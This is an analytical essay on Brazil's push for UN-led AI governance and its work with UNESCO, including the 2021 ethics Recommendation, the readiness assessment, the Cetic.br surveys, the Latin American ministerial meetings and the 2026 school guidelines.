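The best argument for the UN is that the alternatives leave out many countries. The High-level Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the first two AI summits. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. Brazil had endorsed the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration, so it is arguing partly on behalf of countries with less access than it has.

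Universality also matters for legitimacy. A rule on AI may affect jobs, elections and public services in a country that has no frontier developer, and that country's government has a better reason to accept the rule if it helped write it. Correio do Povo's *ONU critica concentração de poder na governança da IA* reports a related complaint by the UN's human rights chief that a few executives control the technology without rules or accountability. But equal votes do not guarantee good rules. Some governments in the General Assembly use AI to watch their own citizens, and Brazil would need their support for the human rights protections that Lula asked for in 2024.

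Within the UN, Brazil prefers the General Assembly as the forum for AI. Brazil was an elected member of the Security Council when the Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023. Its ambassador, Sérgio Danese, warned against concentrating the subject in the Council and favoured the Assembly, where every country takes part. This preference also explains how Lula could trust the UN with AI while saying in 2026 that its credibility had never been so low. According to Xinhua's *Lula advierte de crisis de credibilidad de ONU y pide multilateralismo* (2026), he mainly criticised the Security Council, which he accused of failing to do its job. The Council's five permanent members have no veto over the Panel or the Dialogue.

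### The objections, and Brazil's answers

The UN is slow. Twenty-two months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first Global Dialogue, and Baerbock herself said at the launch that changes which once took centuries now happen in months. Lula partly conceded this in New Delhi, where he said that the technology was advancing rapidly "while multilateralism is dangerously retreating" (ANBA, *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*). He wants to strengthen the UN, including by revising its Charter, but that would take far longer than setting up the two AI bodies did, so it would not solve the problem of speed.

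The UN lacks technical capacity and money. The companies that build frontier models know most about them, and the strongest public testing institutes belong to national governments. The Panel can bring good scientists together, but it has no laboratory. InfoMoney's *Líderes se reúnem na ONU em meio a guerras* (2026) reports that American cuts have damaged the UN's finances. The BRICS statement gives Brazil a partial answer, since its signatories wanted specialised UN agencies to help write technical standards. Lula has not said who should pay for the expertise.

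**The UN cannot make the United States or China restrict a developer**, and neither new body has the power to try. Brazil responds by relying on national law as well. In 2024 Lula defined sovereignty as including the right to legislate and enforce rules at home, "including the digital environment". Brazil has some bargaining power because it has so many ChatGPT users, and a company that wants to keep them must follow Brazilian law. That might protect Brazilian consumers, but it would not let Brazil stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model.

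The hardest objection to answer is that the United States rejects the project. In September 2025 the Security Council held an open debate that the United Nations presented as a way to build a shared understanding of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said there that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Consistent with that position, the United States voted against the Panel five months later.

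CEBRI's *Relatório-Análise* (2025), a Brazilian think tank's comparison of that year's General Assembly speeches by Brazil, the United States and China, treats AI as one of the session's central themes. Washington is open to some cooperation. In his speech, Trump proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. There may be room for agreement on narrow problems like this one. Brazil could also argue that the Panel and the Dialogue do not amount to centralised control, since neither can give orders. But that argument holds only while the two bodies remain weak, and Lula has not explained how the UN could gain real authority over AI without American consent.

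## Brazil's work with UNESCO on AI ethics

UNESCO's member states adopted a detailed text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation), on 23 November 2021. This was almost two years before the Bletchley Park summit and long before the General Assembly set up its two AI bodies. Brazil's later work with UNESCO has been more practical than its diplomacy in New York, and includes surveys of AI use, an assessment of Brazil's readiness for AI, regional meetings and rules for schools.

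### What the UNESCO Recommendation contains

The governments avoided a fixed definition of AI because they expected any definition to go out of date. They addressed systems that process data in ways resembling intelligent behaviour, at every stage from research and funding to dismantling.

The governments set out four values and ten principles. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Six of the principles are common in AI texts: safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and human oversight. The other four are proportionality, sustainability, public awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance with many stakeholders. Most of this is general, but the governments also set a few firm limits. They said nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means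 rating people on their behaviour.

The longest part of UNESCO's *Recomendação sobre a Ética da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), the Portuguese edition of its recommendation on AI ethics, covers 11 policy areas: ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; the environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; the economy and work; and health and social well-being.

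The UNESCO Recommendation is not binding. The governments recommended that each state apply it voluntarily, passing laws where necessary and respecting its own constitution. UNESCO asks for periodic progress reports, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing.

Much of the preamble resembles Lula's speeches. The governments said that low- and middle-income countries had been under-represented in the debate on AI ethics, and that AI could deepen inequality within and between countries. They wanted stronger multilateralism to make access to the technology fairer. They said much less about frontier AI because they finished the text a year before ChatGPT appeared.

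### Brazil's part in the adoption

Jair Bolsonaro was president when Brazil approved the text. All 193 member states backed it after dozens of international consultations, including one in São Paulo in 2019, according to an email that Fabio Eon of UNESCO's Brazilian office sent to the Senate in 2022. There is little public evidence of what Brazil asked for during the drafting. Brazil's support shows that a right-wing government could accept most of the ideas that Lula later took to the summits, at least in a voluntary text.

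The United States took no part in the decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration has announced that the country will leave again at the end of December 2026. The lack of US support weakens UNESCO, as it does the General Assembly's new AI bodies, which the administration also rejects.

### How the readiness assessment works

Governments start from very different positions, so they asked UNESCO for a way to judge how prepared a country is to apply the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO staff designed the readiness assessment with more than 20 outside experts and launched it in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) divides its questions into five dimensions.

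| Dimension | Examples of what the assessors examine |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI strategy and laws, data protection, public procurement, online safety |
| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environmental policy, health, culture |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending and output, AI talent, teaching |
| Economic | Labour markets, investment and output |
| Technological and infrastructural | Connectivity, technical standards, computing power, official statistics |

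UNESCO chooses countries for assessment after consulting its field offices or receiving a request from a government. It seeks senior political support so that ministries will cooperate. It then forms a national team from government, universities, civil society, business and its own staff. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's help.

At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a timetable with it. The team then collects the answers. Some are judgements, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget, or whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them for a public service. Others are figures, many available from international databases. The team can hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing information, and it presents a draft to a wider group at the end.

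The country receives a report on its strengths and gaps and a roadmap of the institutions and policies it should build or improve. UNESCO publishes the report on its online observatory, and the government can ask for a new assessment later. UNESCO gives no overall score because it does not want to rank countries, although it may compare them on particular topics so that they can learn from each other.

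### Brazil's own assessment

UNESCO invited a group led by Edson Prestes, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, to assess Brazil in 2023. *AI and Brazil's Indigenous Populations* (Prestes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group held public hearings and made recommendations. The paper's co-authors include members of the Federal Public Defender's Office, which gives free legal help and defends vulnerable groups, and of LAPIN, a Brazilian organisation that researches internet policy.

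Three years after work on the assessment began, UNESCO does not appear to have published a country report for Brazil, so the main findings, figures and recommendations are not available.

The article gives some idea of the group's concerns, though it presents its authors' own argument and does not summarize the assessment. They write that Brazil has almost 1.7 million indigenous people and 274 indigenous languages, but that the 2021 national AI strategy does not mention indigenous peoples. They count only one indigenous speaker at a public hearing during the congressional debates on AI, Time'i Assurini in October 2023, and credit civil society with getting him there. The group made a special effort to bring indigenous people and quilombolas (members of communities founded by people who escaped slavery) to its hearings for the readiness assessment.

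Brazil was one of four countries, with Chile, Morocco and Senegal, in a project UNESCO ran with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. Other countries have got further than Brazil. Chile was the first of 14 Latin American countries using UNESCO's method to finish, according to Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology*. Paraguay and El Salvador have also presented reports.

Brazil lacks a report like Chile's, which UNESCO and the Chilean government spent a year on, consulting more than 300 people. The assessors found fast internet connections but low public spending on research and development, at 0.34 per cent of GDP in 2020, and more than twice as much AI talent among men as among women. Chileans can now check whether their government follows the assessors' advice to strengthen its data protection and cybersecurity laws and to create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test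 new products under supervision.

### Cetic.br and the data on AI use

Brazil has been more successful at producing data. Cetic.br, a research centre in São Paulo, measures how Brazilians use digital technology. It is a department of NIC.br, which carries out the decisions of the Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br. In 2012 Cetic.br became a UNESCO Category 2 centre, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it.

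Cetic.br's 2025 survey of government found that 59 per cent of federal and state bodies had used AI in the previous 12 months. *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial* gives figures of 94 per cent for the judiciary, 83 per cent for legislatures and 55 per cent for the executive. The figure was 70 per cent for federal bodies and 58 per cent for state ones. The survey counts an office that tried one tool the same as one that relies on AI every day, so it measures how widely AI has spread but not how much officials depend on it. The judiciary's lead still matters because a biased or mistaken system can do particular harm in a court.

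Cetic.br also co-wrote, with UNESCO and the science ministry, the G20's *Toolkit for AI Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which Brazil presented to the group that year. The toolkit includes international data on supercomputers, research papers, patents and AI laws, and is separate from Brazil's own readiness assessment. In April, Cetic.br (2026) announced that it is a partner in a new UNESCO-led observatory on AI in education for Latin America and the Caribbean.

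### The regional meetings

Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF (the region's development bank) brought ministers and senior officials to Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. Brazil was one of 20 countries that signed the resulting Santiago Declaration on ethical AI, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). In *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*, InvestChile, the Chilean government's investment agency, describes the aim as finding a common regional voice on AI regulation and governance.

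Brazil continued to attend ministerial meetings on AI in 2024. In August, it was among the 17 participants at a meeting in Cartagena, Colombia. The meeting's declaration, published by Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC, 2024), stressed the importance of the process begun in Santiago and of its regional working group on AI. The OECD also lists Brazil among the 15 participants at the second ministerial summit on AI ethics, held in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October.

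A third summit took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, again with support from UNESCO and CAF. The participants approved a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 on regulation, jobs and skills, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The OECD's summary does not list the participants, so it is unclear whether Brazil attended.

These meetings fit Brazil's general argument because governments talk to each other under a UN agency and focus on development. Yet Brazil, the region's largest country, has hosted none of them. Chile started the process, and Colombia, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic have continued it. Brazil has put more effort into larger groups such as the G20 and BRICS, where it can reach the governments of countries that build frontier AI.

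### Climate and information integrity

Brazil also took the lead in the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which it launched with UNESCO and the UN at the G20 summit in Rio in November 2024. Governments contribute to a UNESCO-managed fund that supports research and public communication against climate disinformation.

AI is a side issue in this initiative. Text and image generators make it cheaper to produce false claims about the climate, and recommendation algorithms help decide who sees them. Research on disinformation may help governments understand these problems, but the initiative is not a forum for writing rules on AI models.

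On 16 November 2026, Brazil joined an international commitment to the sustainable development of AI at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos* (2026).

### Has UNESCO influenced Brazilian rules?

On 10 November 2026 the Brazilian government announced national guidelines on AI for public and private schools and universities. The National Education Council had proposed them, and institutions have a year to adapt, according to Agência Gov's *Governo do Brasil estabelece diretrizes para uso responsável da IA na educação* (2026).

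NovoEste's *Letramento digital precisa vir antes de uso da IA, diz Unesco* (2026) reports that UNESCO was one of the organisations that helped draft the guidelines. They ban pupils from using AI in the first years of basic education and allow it in secondary school. Schools may not enter pupils' photographs or personal information into AI platforms. Rebeca Otero, who coordinates UNESCO's education work in Brazil, said that pupils need to think critically about AI before they use it, and to understand how it finds information and how reliable its answers are. This is close to the principle of awareness and literacy in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. UNESCO's role in the drafting is well documented, but it does not show that the drafters relied on the Recommendation.

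The link to Brazil's AI bill is weaker. In October 2022, while a commission of jurists was preparing a draft for the Senate, Eon emailed them the UNESCO Recommendation in Portuguese as a "modest contribution". The jurists had the text before they finished, but this does not show whether they used it.

Bill 2338 of 2023, which grew out of the jurists' work, provides for human oversight and bans social scoring by public authorities. The UNESCO Recommendation contains both ideas, but the European Commission had already put them in its proposed AI law in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members voted. The jurists could have taken them from either text or from the wider debate.

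In November 2022, Brazil's Federal Public Defender's Office explicitly cited the UNESCO Recommendation in a dispute over the registration of traditional fishers. The government required facial recognition from people who used some of its online services, and the registration system failed to recognise many of the fishers, including indigenous people and quilombolas, according to Prestes and colleagues. The Office recommended that the government drop the requirement and apply the UNESCO Recommendation. Using a voluntary text as an argument against the state is one way it can have an effect. But the Office could only recommend a change, and Prestes and colleagues were still criticising the system in July 2024.

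### The problem of enforcement

The fishing case illustrates the usual criticism of ethics recommendations, that nobody can enforce them. Brazil approved the UNESCO Recommendation a year before its own public defenders had to ask the government to follow it. A fisher whom the software rejects cannot get a binding decision from UNESCO. The Recommendation has even less force over companies, because governments adopted it and companies have only the duties that national law gives them.

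UNESCO accepts part of this criticism. Gabriela Ramos, then its assistant director-general for social and human sciences, wrote in the foreword to UNESCO's methodology that self-regulation was insufficient and that AI needed capable governments and accountable developers. On this view, countries enforce the rules through national law, and UNESCO helps them write that law and build the institutions to support it. The readiness assessment is meant to show governments what they lack and give them a reason to invest in it. UNESCO's current head has also described a modest role for the organisation, saying it could be a "moderator" in the AI debate, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Unesco pode exercer papel "moderador" no debate sobre IA, afirma diretor* (2026).

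This is a reasonable answer for an agency with no power over its members, but it works only if governments act on the advice and the public can see what the advice was. The approach worked for the school guidelines, where UNESCO's expertise went into national rules with a deadline. The readiness assessment has not yet had that effect in Brazil. Without a published report, neither Congress nor the groups that spoke at the hearings can hold the government to the assessment's recommendations.
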